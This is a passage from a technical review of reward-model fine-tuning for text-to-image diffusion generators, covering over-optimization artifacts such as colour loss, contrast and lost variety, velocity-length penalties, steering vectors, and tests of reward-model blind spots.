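The paired method reached its best epoch 2.5 times sooner than Flow-GRPO stopped improving, counted in epochs or images, but only 1.25 times sooner counted in weight updates. In measured GPU time it was 4.2 times sooner, though much of that difference comes from inefficient code. McAllister and colleagues estimate that without overhead an epoch would take about 1,590 seconds with their method and 1,560 with Flow-GRPO.

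The word "epoch" causes the most confusion because its length varies widely between papers. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for three epochs, or about 3,000 steps. The scores in their HPSv2 run began to collapse soon after step 1,200, early in the second epoch. Two of Hong and colleagues' epochs contain roughly as many weight updates as 1,000 epochs of Flow-GRPO in McAllister and colleagues' runs.

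Two runs with the same number of updates can differ greatly. In the table by He and colleagues, DiffusionNFT reached almost the same GenEval score as Flow-GRPO in a fifth of the steps, but had lost more quality and variety by then. The number of images per step also varies widely. For their smaller experiments, including the animal prompts, Clark and colleagues used 4 images a step for 2,000 steps, or 8,000 images. That is fewer than McAllister and colleagues generated in 10 epochs, but the reward gradient was informative enough to make the animals collapse into near-identical pictures.

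GPU hours depend on the code, the hardware and the number of sampling steps. When McAllister and colleagues reduced the sampling steps during Flow-GRPO training from 40 to 10, the measured time per epoch fell from 2,737 to 768 seconds. The runs by He and colleagues also used 10 sampling steps, and each weight update took about 49 seconds on eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. At that rate, their runs of 2,000 updates would have needed about 218 GPU hours, on A800s rather than H200s.

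The number of images generated is probably the best single unit for comparing policy-gradient runs, because each image supplies one reward. It works badly for reward backpropagation, where each image also supplies a detailed gradient. If two runs use the same reward function, it is better still to compare them at equal reward scores, as McAllister and colleagues did with epochs 70 and 830.

Stopping a run early does not necessarily give the best generator. Clark and colleagues tuned on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check for over-optimization. They found that shrinking the final model's added LoRA weights toward zero worked better than choosing an earlier checkpoint or using a KL penalty. The same artifact could therefore be weaker in a late model with reduced LoRA weights than in an earlier checkpoint with full weights.

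### The order of onset

As far as the published runs can show, loss of variety appears before the other artifacts. McAllister and colleagues found that variety fell under every reward they tried, fastest with PickScore and slowest with prompt match alone. At equal reward, Flow-GRPO and the paired method had lost about the same amount of variety, so the loss depends more closely on the reward than the stripes do.

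Oversaturation became a problem after about 173,000 images with the paired method. With Flow-GRPO, stripes were visible by 518,000 images and the cartoon style by 579,000. Because these counts come from different algorithms, they don't establish that saturation generally precedes stripes. Flow-GRPO never reached the paired method's highest rewards, so it may not have reached the point where colours become extreme.

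Janus-Pro collapsed after step 1,200. In a separate 480-step run, lettering began to spread around the middle. Neither change can be placed reliably among the image counts above.

Published work does not show when several common artifacts begin during training. Gloss, red or purple tints, blurred backgrounds and ripples at edges appear only in images from finished runs or images with no training step given. Muted colour under PickScore appears in a snapshot at epoch 200, but the snapshot does not show when it began. The ReFL pictures show noise growing as training continued, but under a different method and reward.

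Base models already draw broken shapes, so finding out when any increase began would require counting them at regular intervals, starting with the untuned model. Hong and colleagues tracked the score from ArtifactReward, their detector for such faults, throughout training. The score is higher for cleaner images, and it did not rise meaningfully under any of the ordinary rewards.

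## Measurements of contrast, colour and internal signals

Researchers judged most of the faults described so far by eye, and people can disagree about words such as "muted" and "oversaturated". For example, one person may call a picture with hard contrast and weak colour harsh, while another calls it drained. In 2026 several groups measured contrast and colour, and two of them also looked at what tuning changes inside the generator.

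### Contrast and colour as numbers

Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, start from the red, green and blue values of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and convert them to one brightness channel and two colour channels:

Y = 0.2126·R + 0.7152·G + 0.0722·B

C_b = (B − Y) / 1.8556

C_r = (R − Y) / 1.5748

Y is the brightness. C_b is positive for bluish pixels and negative for yellowish ones, C_r is positive for reddish pixels, and both are zero for any shade of grey. The two statistics are then

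luminance energy = Var(Y)

chroma energy = Var(C_b) + Var(C_r)

where the variance runs over all the pixels of one image. Pan and colleagues average the results over a test set.

Variance measures how far pixels lie from the image's own average, so these statistics can't detect a change that shifts the whole frame evenly, such as a colour cast or brightening. They are also squared quantities, so if chroma energy falls by half, the colours still lie about 71% as far from their average as before.

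Luminance energy sums variation at every scale, from a dark foreground against a bright sky down to single-pixel speckle, so a rise can mean harder contrast, sharper edges or more noise. Separating coarse variation from fine would help. The 2025 paper *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* made this separation for guidance and traced oversaturation mainly to the coarse part of the signal.

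CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look about equally different to people, gives another measure. Each pixel has a lightness L\*, a position a\* between green and red, and a position b\* between blue and yellow. Its chroma is

C\* = √(a\*² + b\*²)

which is its distance from grey. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PDMD*, a paper on speeding up video generators, report the mean of C\* and also a saturation figure, the mean of C\* divided by the mean of L\*. The two can diverge. When the untuned video generator Wan2.1 took 4 sampling steps instead of 50, C\* rose from 21.5 to 27.6, or 28%, but saturation more than doubled, from 0.587 to 1.233. Most of that increase must come from darker frames. No reward was involved, so a large change in saturation can come from the sampler alone.

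| Statistic | Rises with | A flat orange frame | A black-and-white photograph with deep shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance energy | Contrast, sharpening, noise | Zero | High |
| Chroma energy | Differences in colour across the frame | Zero | Zero |
| CIELAB chroma | Distance of the pixels from grey | High | Zero |
| CIELAB saturation | Distance from grey, and darkness | High | Zero |

### Longer velocities and harder contrast

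Pan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with DiffusionNFT (described earlier), advantage-weighted matching (AWM) and a version of DPO. AWM trains the generator on its own samples the same way it was pre-trained, but weights each sample by its advantage. The DPO version keeps generating new images and pairs the best with the worst.

With all three methods, the tuned model's velocity vector was 5% to 15% longer than the base model's at each sampling step, and the excess was fairly even from the first step to the last. The images had over-sharpened edges, boosted contrast and unnatural white balance. In the two settings for which the paper gives figures, luminance energy rose by 24% and 46%. Chroma energy also moved away from the base model's level. Pan and colleagues treat a move in either direction as a fault, because high chroma energy means oversaturated colour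 and low chroma energy means drained colour.

They link the two findings with a short calculation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. If ε is the starting noise and D is the whole distance that the sampler covers, with the sign chosen so that the sampler subtracts it, the finished latent is

x_0 = ε − D

Now suppose that every step becomes longer by a fraction δ and keeps its direction. The distance becomes (1 + δ)D, and since D = ε − x_0, the new endpoint is

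x_0′ = ε − (1 + δ)(ε − x_0) = (1 + δ)·x_0 − δ·ε

The sampler overshoots. It exaggerates the image and subtracts a faint copy of the starting noise. The energy of a latent is the sum of its squared values, and because the image and the starting noise are nearly uncorrelated, their energies simply add:

energy of x_0′ ≈ (1 + δ)² · energy of x_0 + δ² · energy of ε

If δ = 0.10 and the image and the noise have equal energy, the formula gives 1.21 + 0.01 = 1.22, so velocities that are 10% too long add about 22% to the latent's energy. For the measured range of 5% to 15%, it predicts increases of 10.5% to 34.5%.

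The measured 24% falls inside that range and corresponds to a δ of about 11%. The measured 46% falls outside it, since it would need velocities about 19% too long, more than Pan and colleagues found. A mismatch of this size isn't surprising, because the formula describes the latent, while the measurement was made on the decoded picture. The decoder doesn't necessarily pass on extra energy in proportion, and it may put more of it into brightness than into colour.

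A deeper weakness of the calculation is that it keeps the velocities fixed after the sampler begins to overshoot. A real network recomputes the velocity from the current blend at every step, which can correct the error. For example, if a generator can draw only one image, its velocity always points from the current blend to that image, so steps that are 10% too long still end almost exactly there. The formula shows that a modest change in velocity could be large enough to matter, but it doesn't prove that the longer velocity causes the contrast.

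### Why shortening the steps doesn't repair a tuned model

Guidance also lengthens the velocity, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged, and the resulting artifacts are easy to remove. The STIV paper on video generation removed them by rescaling the guided velocity to the length of the prompted prediction while keeping its direction.

Pan and colleagues tried the same repair on their tuned models. At each step they replaced the velocity v with

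v′ = (‖v_base‖ / ‖v‖) · v

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and v_base is the base model's velocity for the same blend. The images still had over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting, and the rescaling added artifacts of its own.

Their explanation is that the extra length was trained into the weights, and the rest of the network adapted to it. The endpoint formula suggests a more concrete version. A high-contrast latent lies further from the starting noise than a flat one, so a generator that has learned to draw high-contrast pictures *needs* longer velocities to reach them. Shortening the steps by 9% amounts to setting δ = −0.09, and the endpoint becomes

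0.91·x_0 + 0.09·ε

The sampler stops before it reaches a clean image, and some of the starting noise remains. On this reading, the long velocity results at least partly from the high-contrast images and does not cause them. Pan and colleagues leave open why the velocity lengthens.

The rescaling showed that PickScore hardly depends on the extra length. In four settings it changed PickScore by at most 0.004, compared with gains from tuning of 0.08 to 0.10. HPSv2 was more sensitive to it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuning had raised HPSv2 from 0.289 to 0.308, and rescaling lowered it to 0.300, a loss of about two-fifths of the gain. On FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a newer flow model, the loss was only about a twentieth of the gain.

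Pan and colleagues also calculated, for 6,400 images, how the reward would change with a slightly longer velocity at each step. It would rise for some images and fall for others. The average change was close to zero, and the spread between images was 3 to 100 times as large as the average. They conclude that lengthening the velocity does not consistently increase the reward.

That conclusion is too strong for the steps where the ratio was near 3. If the images are independent, the random error in an average over 6,400 images is one-eightieth of the spread, so an average that is a third of the spread is well above the error. Training also averages over many images, so a small but consistent push builds up. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that the reward slowly lengthens the velocity. A better test is to prevent the lengthening during training and measure how much reward the generator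 loses.

### A penalty on the excess

NormGuard, the method that gives the paper its title, is such a test. It adds a term to the training loss:

penalty = λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v_base‖²) / ‖v_base‖²)

This hinge penalty is zero unless the velocity is longer than the base model's, whatever its direction. A velocity 10% longer than the base model's is penalized by 0.21λ. The KL penalty, by contrast, also restrains the changes of direction that improve the images.

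Pan and colleagues trained seven pairs of models, one with the penalty and one without in each pair. Two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, compared the images from each pair, using 300 samples and three random seeds. A separate detector of AI-generated images produced a "RealScore", which is higher for images that look more like photographs. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The win rates exclude ties.

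| Reward | Generator and method | Reward score | Qwen3.5 win rate | GPT-4.1 win rate | RealScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT | 0.869, 0.866 | 35%, 64% | 30%, 67% | 0.248, 0.310 |
| PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, DPO | 0.849, 0.851 | 28%, 68% | 20%, 47% | 0.468, 0.472 |
| PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, AWM | 0.869, 0.880 | 28%, 72% | 23%, 73% | 0.283, 0.269 |
| PickScore | FLUX.2, DiffusionNFT | 0.905, 0.910 | 38%, 47% | 46%, 51% | 0.239, 0.274 |
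| PickScore | FLUX.2, AWM | 0.886, 0.886 | 41%, 59% | 38%, 55% | 0.277, 0.320 |
| HPSv2 | SD 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT | 0.308, 0.309 | 42%, 58% | 47%, 52% | 0.218, 0.299 |
| HPSv2 | FLUX.2, DiffusionNFT | 0.315, 0.311 | 36%, 63% | 36%, 60% | 0.240, 0.274 |

Both judges preferred the penalized model in all seven settings, and the reward barely changed. This suggests that a generator can get nearly all of the reward without the longer velocity, and it is much better evidence for that than the sensitivity calculation. The penalty also brought luminance and chroma energy closer to the base model's levels. This doesn't settle whether the longer velocity causes the higher contrast or the reverse, since a limit on velocity would limit high-contrast images in either case.

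The judges assessed photographic realism, which is narrower than image quality. They had instructions to choose the image that looked more like a genuine photograph and to look for oily surfaces, halos around edges, clipped highlights and colour casts. This criterion suits the faults at issue, but it makes little sense for the test prompts that called for an abstract painting. The comparisons also leave out the untuned generators, so they can't show how much of the lost realism the penalty restored.

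The unpenalized DPO model had a RealScore of 0.468, far above those of the DiffusionNFT and AWM models, which had been tuned to a somewhat higher PickScore. Adding the penalty changed DPO's RealScore by only 0.004. DPO seems to have damaged realism less to begin with, as one would expect from its mild effect in earlier comparisons, but the judges still preferred the penalized version by a wide margin.

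A simpler explanation for these results would be that the penalty slows training, leaving the model less optimized. Pan and colleagues checked this on FLUX.2 with DiffusionNFT. Between iterations 160 and 200 of the unpenalized run, PickScore rose from 0.898 to 0.905 while RealScore fell from 0.259 to 0.240, a small case of over-optimization. At iteration 200, the penalized model scored 0.910 on PickScore and 0.274 on RealScore. Both scores were higher than those of all three unpenalized checkpoints they tested, so stopping the unpenalized run at any of those points would not have matched it. They didn't report checkpoints from before iteration 160, which might have looked more realistic at a lower reward.

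The length penalty also worked alongside KL regularization. With a KL weight of 0.001, it raised RealScore from 0.256 to 0.329, the highest in any of the FLUX.2 runs, and lowered PickScore by only 0.004.

The paper's claim that the benefit grows with fewer sampling steps is less well supported. Going from 28 steps to 4 widened the judge's preference from 47–38 to 60–40, but much of the change came from ties disappearing. RealScore fell by about 0.05 both with and without the penalty.

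### A score gain that comes with less colour

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) measured colour in two models released by the developers of Flow-GRPO, a method that Pan and colleagues did not test. Flow-GRPO's updates depend on the probability of each sampling step. Both models are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, one with a KL penalty and one without. Meral, Oktay and colleagues compared them with the base model on 2,048 test prompts. They used a guidance strength of 4.5 for every model, so guidance can't explain the differences.

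The model tuned with the KL penalty kept 0.550 of the base model's chroma energy, and the one tuned without it kept 0.379. Measured as distance from the average colour, they kept about 74% and 62%. The loss is large, and this is the first measurement on this scale to support reports by Shen and colleagues and McAllister and colleagues of a muted look under PickScore.

Leaving out the KL penalty increased the gain in PickScore by only about 9%, from 1.560 to 1.693 in raw units, but reduced the chroma energy that remained with the penalty by nearly a third.

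The tuned model's muted colours account for only a small part of its gain in PickScore. Meral and colleagues fitted one global adjustment of colour and tone that made the base model's images match the tuned model's palette, then applied it to the base model's images for other prompts. The adjusted images recovered 8% of the tuned model's gain.

The 8% figure probably underestimates colour's contribution, because a global adjustment treats every picture alike. It can't desaturate the background while keeping the subject vivid, or choose a palette to suit the prompt. Still, such colour changes would need a very large effect to account for the other 92%. The low figure also fits the finding that colour made almost no difference to which images won in PickScore's training data.

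Tuning's gain also doesn't seem to come from imitating stronger guidance, at least for this generator, which already used moderate guidance. When Meral and colleagues raised the base model's guidance from 4.5 to 6, PickScore didn't change, and at 7.5 it fell by 0.05.

### One fixed shift reproduces the look

The main experiment in the same paper shows how simple the change inside the generator can be. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passes its internal representation of the image and the prompt through a stack of blocks. Meral and colleagues froze the base model and added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the output of each block. The vectors differ between blocks, between early and late sampling steps, and between the passes with and without the prompt, but they are the same for every prompt, every starting noise and every part of the picture. They contain 288,768 numbers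 in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA weights added to the tuned model.

Meral and colleagues chose the vectors by minimizing the squared difference between the velocities of the steered base model and those of the tuned model. They did not use the reward in this step.

| | Tuned with KL | Base plus vectors | Tuned without KL | Base plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore gain | 1.560 | 1.416 | 1.693 | 1.612 |
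| Chroma energy, relative to base | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.379 | 0.377 |
| Variety within a prompt, relative to base | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.456 | 0.457 |

The vectors reproduced 91% of the gain in one case and 95% in the other, with almost exactly the same loss of colour and variety. Tuning roughly halved variety, which is the average difference between images generated from the same prompt, measured with the image-recognition network DINOv3. Without a prompt, the model tuned with KL kept 0.850 of the base model's variety, and the steered model kept 0.847.

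The match does not show that the palette is related to the reward, because the vectors were fitted to copy the tuned model's velocities and would have copied its palette either way. Meral and colleagues also trained a set of vectors from zero with Flow-GRPO, using PickScore directly, and these slightly exceeded the tuned model's gain. Checking whether these vectors also reduce colour would be a better test of how closely the palette is tied to the score, but the paper gives colour figures only for the fitted vectors.

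The match does show that a single shift, applied regardless of prompt, is enough to produce the colour loss, so the loss doesn't depend on anything the tuned model learned about particular prompts. The muted palette resembles a style that the base model could already draw and that tuning made the default. This helps explain why style drift spreads easily to prompts outside the training set, as it did in Black and colleagues' animal experiments.

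The timing of the gain also suggests that colour was not its main source. Vectors applied only during the early, noisier half of the sampling steps raised PickScore by 1.155, while those applied only during the later half raised it by 0.244. Exact colours settle late, so most of what PickScore rewarded was probably in place before the final palette. Measuring chroma energy separately for the two halves would show whether the late steps cause most of the colour loss. If they do, a developer could perhaps use the unmodified base model for those steps and keep most of the gain.

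The colour loss thus accompanies the reward gain but contributes little to it. Restoring the base model's palette after generation might therefore undo only a small part of the improvement in PickScore, although Meral and colleagues didn't try the adjustment in that direction.

### Brighter and whiter images under ImageReward

In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tracked five statistics simpler than luminance energy and chroma energy: brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. Brightness can reveal that a picture is too bright all over, which neither energy measure would register. They tuned generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using ImageReward as the reward. These generators draw a named class of object, such as a scorpion or a bus, and don't take free-form prompts.

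The experiment used training strengths λ of 1, 10 and 40, where λ is 1/β in the notation used earlier for the KL penalty. At low strength, the images kept faults from the base models, including a dog with a malformed face and a bus with a distorted chassis. Higher strengths corrected some of these shapes but made the images noticeably brighter and whiter.

This gives some support to the link between ImageReward and overexposure, which the SRPO paper had stated without a training run. The link remains uncertain for text-to-image models because nobody reported that Zhang and colleagues' noisy ReFL images were too bright.

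Beltran-Velez and colleagues think the trouble arises partly because a single reward is used both to repair broken shapes and to satisfy taste. To separate these aims, they first tuned each generator with a reward from a network trained to tell real photographs from the generator's own output, and then tuned it on ImageReward. When drift in each of the five statistics was similar, the two-stage models scored higher on HPSv2, which had not been used in training. Their sample images kept coherent shapes and natural colour even at λ = 40. A generator that starts with fewer faults apparently needs less of the ImageReward tuning that turns its pictures white.

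### Why "oversaturated" doesn't fit every case

The extra image energy described in *NormGuard* is compatible with the missing colour described in the steering-vector study, because contrast can rise while colour falls. For example, if luminance carries 90% of the energy in a set of pictures and chroma carries 10%, a 24% rise in luminance energy and a 45% fall in chroma energy would increase the total by about 17%. The pictures would have deeper shadows, brighter highlights and less colour.

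This is the most likely description of the usual result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, but the evidence comes from different tuning methods. The velocity measurements cover DiffusionNFT, AWM and DPO, while the colour loss of 45% to 62% comes from Flow-GRPO. Meral and colleagues don't report luminance energy or velocity length for their models, but both Flow-GRPO models are public, so anyone could measure these.

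The colour loss also limits what the overshoot formula can explain. Lengthening every step equally would exaggerate the whole latent, including its colour. If colour fades instead, tuning must also have changed the velocity's direction, and correcting only its length could not restore the colour.

The direction of the colour change also depends on the reward. HPSv2 pushed colour in the opposite direction in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Even with PickScore, McAllister and colleagues' long run with the paired method ended in extreme saturation rather than muted colour. A report that a tuned model has "unnatural colour" is therefore of little use unless it gives the direction of the change.

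A loss of colour is not always a fault. *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (2026) examined guided images from untuned generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, and found that their colours were too strong to look real. Its correction lowered a saturation measure by 0.08 to 0.11 and raised a score for colour fidelity, with comparable image quality and prompt match. PickScore tuning may therefore remove some colour that a photograph of the same scene would not have. Beltran-Velez and colleagues plotted their statistics against those of real ImageNet photographs, which shows whether a change brings images closer to real photographs or overshoots them. The figures of 0.550 and 0.379 have only the base model as their reference, so they show how much colour was lost but not how much of it should have stayed.

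## Tests of whether reward models notice the artifacts

Images from a tuned generator are only indirect evidence of which faults its reward model fails to penalize. A more direct test, which needs no training, compares a reward model's scores for two images for the same prompt, one clean and one with a visible fault. If the fault doesn't affect the score, the reward won't push the generator to remove it during training. If the faulty image scores higher, training may add more of the fault.

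### Clean images against broken ones

Hong and colleagues built such a test from 202 image pairs, using human judgment to decide which images had structural artifacts. A scorer received one point for each pair in which it rated the clean image higher and half a point for each tie, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
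|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

MANIQA, like DeQA, rates technical image quality. Random scoring of the 202 pairs would rate the clean image higher 101 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(202 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The count would fall between 87 and 115 about 95% of the time. HPSv2 rated the clean image higher in 108 pairs, well inside that range, so its result is compatible with guessing.

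The aesthetic predictor's 84 and MANIQA's 80 are below the range. Guessing would give results this far off only about 2% and 0.4% of the time, respectively, so both scorers seem to favour the flawed image. With eight scorers, though, a result as extreme as the aesthetic predictor's would turn up by luck about one time in seven, while MANIQA's is harder to attribute to luck.

Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs. When the scores differed, the intact image usually scored higher (46 of 59 pairs for Grounding DINO and 39 of 53 for ORM), so their weakness is low sensitivity rather than a preference for broken shapes. In group-relative training, two images with the same score get the same advantage, so these rewards usually don't penalize the generator for a bent leg.

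The images in a pair can differ in more than the artifact. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM, which measures prompt match, also scored the flawed image higher, so that image may have followed the prompt better. The test measures whether an artifact outweighs the other differences between the images. That is what matters in training, but a scorer that prefers the flawed image may still detect the artifact. Painting a sixth finger into a clean image and scoring it again would isolate the artifact's effect.

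The test also covers only structural faults, so it can't show whether these scorers detect gloss, stripes or oversaturation. The eight scorers don't include PickScore, the reward in many of the training runs described earlier.

ImageReward may have done best because of what its annotators were asked to judge. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), they rated fidelity as well as prompt match and harmlessness, while PickScore's annotators gave one open-ended verdict. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another bias. Scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 correlate with how attractive a face is, and ImageReward is less affected. The paper suggests this is because ImageReward's instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Neither paper tested the effect of the instructions directly. Although ImageReward detects broken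 shapes, tuning on it with ReFL still produced high-frequency noise.

### A reward that looks for artifacts

Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for the faults that the others missed. ArtifactReward shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and asks whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. If "yes" gets 0.2 and "no" gets 0.6, the image scores 0.75.

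The model's weights stay fixed, and only the question changes. The search began with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" In each round, the program collects images for which the current question gives the wrong answer, generates written reflections on why it failed, and uses them to produce new versions of the question. It scores each version on labelled images by

y · log p_yes + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_yes)

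where y is 1 for a flawed image and 0 for a clean one, and p_yes is rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The best versions go into the next round. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. Without that last instruction, the reward might penalize a surreal painting for being surreal.

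ArtifactReward reached an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs, with 161 right, 2 tied and 39 wrong. That figure may be too high, because the search used about 200 labelled images and Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate from these. The same team also chose the pairs and designed the reward, so both reflect the same idea of what counts as an artifact. The comparison includes only the optimized question, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed.

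### Adding the missing signal to training

Training with ArtifactReward gives better evidence because it tests whether faults persist because the usual rewards fail to detect them. If so, adding a reward that detects them should make the images more realistic. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to their four Janus-Pro setups and to T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines several rewards, including HPSv2, Grounding DINO and ORM. Each pair of figures gives the WISE score without ArtifactReward, then with it. The 7B results come from the paper's supplement.

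| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.452, 0.576 | 0.612, 0.547 | 0.475, 0.661 | 0.653, 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410, 0.555 | 0.440, 0.507 | 0.517, 0.630 | 0.544, 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475, 0.560 | 0.506, 0.510 | 0.580, 0.636 | 0.598, 0.584 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481, 0.577 | 0.596, 0.521 | 0.570, 0.647 | 0.676, 0.588 |
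| T2I-R1 | 0.495, 0.558 | 0.568, 0.520 | 0.593, 0.645 | 0.673, 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. Aesthetics fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in the six that involved HPSv2, while in the other four it rose or barely changed. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which fits HPSv2's bias toward vivid images.

A second reward can also help just by diluting the first, as may have happened when Xue and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2.1. But dilution would only move a model back toward its untuned state, and every run with ArtifactReward ended with higher realism than the untuned model (0.355 at 1B and 0.547 at 7B). Dilution therefore can't explain the whole gain in realism, though it may explain some of the lost aesthetics.

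GPT-4o, which judges WISE, and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models judging realism, so they could overlook the same faults. On a second benchmark with its own fine-tuned judges, perceived quality rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but by 0.022 at most. The experiment is still good evidence that the faults, most of which existed before tuning, persist after it partly because the usual rewards don't penalize them.

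Other developers have added similar rewards. *PortraitGen* (2026) argues that current reward models are too insensitive to AI artifacts in portraits and trains a separate reward to penalize them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators. Its developers still added a penalty for reward hacking, so the votes alone were apparently not enough.

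### Do reward models penalize detail?

An over-smoothed picture may contain nothing broken, so the pair test can't show whether reward models favour it. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that models built on CLIP and BLIP do favour plain images. A prompt describes only part of a good picture, and detail that it doesn't mention makes the image and the text less alike. They express this as

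CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(t) is the information in the prompt, I(v) is the information in the image, and I(v;t) is what they share. Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image with 16 units, 8 of them shared with the prompt, scores 8/√160, or 0.63. A richer image with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores 9/√360, or 0.47. The richer image covers more of the prompt and still scores lower.

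The formula is an analogy, because CLIP doesn't compute any of these quantities. It also conflicts with Ba and colleagues' premise that CLIP's training keeps only the minimum image information needed to match text. If CLIP discarded all other detail, that detail couldn't lower the score.

To test the idea, they had language models add detail about style and atmosphere to 800 prompts. Six generators then made images from both versions. Images from the expanded prompts got lower average scores from CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore with all six generators, while the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored them higher. But the HPSv2 drop was only 0.001 for five of the six generators, whereas DRaFT tuning raised the same score by 0.084 in the experiments described earlier. Some of the drop in scores may also be deserved, since a longer prompt can make an image match the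 original request less closely.

By contrast, another result in the same paper suggests that HPSv2 and PickScore are not strongly biased against detail. Ba and colleagues used rewritten prompts to make 360,000 richer images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and compared these with images that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2 scored the richer image higher in 72% of test pairs and PickScore in 75%, compared with 58% for ImageReward and 53% for CLIP. However, the richer images came from a newer generator, so they were probably better in other ways too.

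Those pairs were labeled without any votes, on the assumption that the richer image is better. Ba and colleagues' own scorer matched these labels 100% of the time, but a network could do that by learning to recognize images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On pairs that users had judged, the scorer matched their choices 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

The tuning results don't support the claim well either. Ba and colleagues applied DRaFT to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and warn that existing rewards steer such strong generators toward sparse images. But they report that tuning on PickScore added detail while distorting style and colour, and the tuned model's GenEval score for colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Tuning on HPSv2 changed the tone and added little detail, and tuning on ImageReward changed almost nothing. The model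 collapsed when trained on CLIP, with its overall GenEval score falling from 0.69 to 0.13. It could rarely draw even one requested object, so that result is poor evidence about detail.

Results also conflict in the inpainting experiments by Shen, Yuan and colleagues, where HPSv2 led to busy pictures and PickScore to simple ones. Plain CLIP similarity therefore plausibly penalizes details the prompt doesn't mention, but the evidence that preference models in general share this bias is weak. A simpler explanation for smooth surfaces, at least under HPSv2, is that the model's low input resolution hides the loss of fine texture.

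### Scores that rise too steeply

A reward model's score may also respond to changes that a person would hardly see. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They measure a reward's sharpness as

S = average over images x of [r(x) − min r(x + ε)], with ‖ε‖ < ρ

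Sharpness is the largest drop in the score r that any change to the image smaller than ρ can cause. Moving the image one step of length ρ against the gradient gives an estimate of it. For a small step the drop is about ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖, so for a fixed ρ, sharpness is roughly proportional to the steepness of the score. A score that falls steeply in one direction rises about as steeply in the opposite direction, which is the one reward backpropagation follows.

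Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness during training. They used PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness caused the lower scores, because anything that grows during a run while those scores fall, including colour saturation, would show a similar correlation.

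They also changed the training. Their method makes a tiny change to each generated image that lowers its score, then trains the generator to raise the altered image's score. Training then gives little reward for high scores that vanish when a few pixel values shift. The method applies the same idea to the generator's weights, and it doesn't require retraining the reward model. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, with HPSv2.1 scores multiplied by 100. AlignProp, a relative of DRaFT, follows the gradient through a random number of sampling steps.

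| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| The same, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| The same, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

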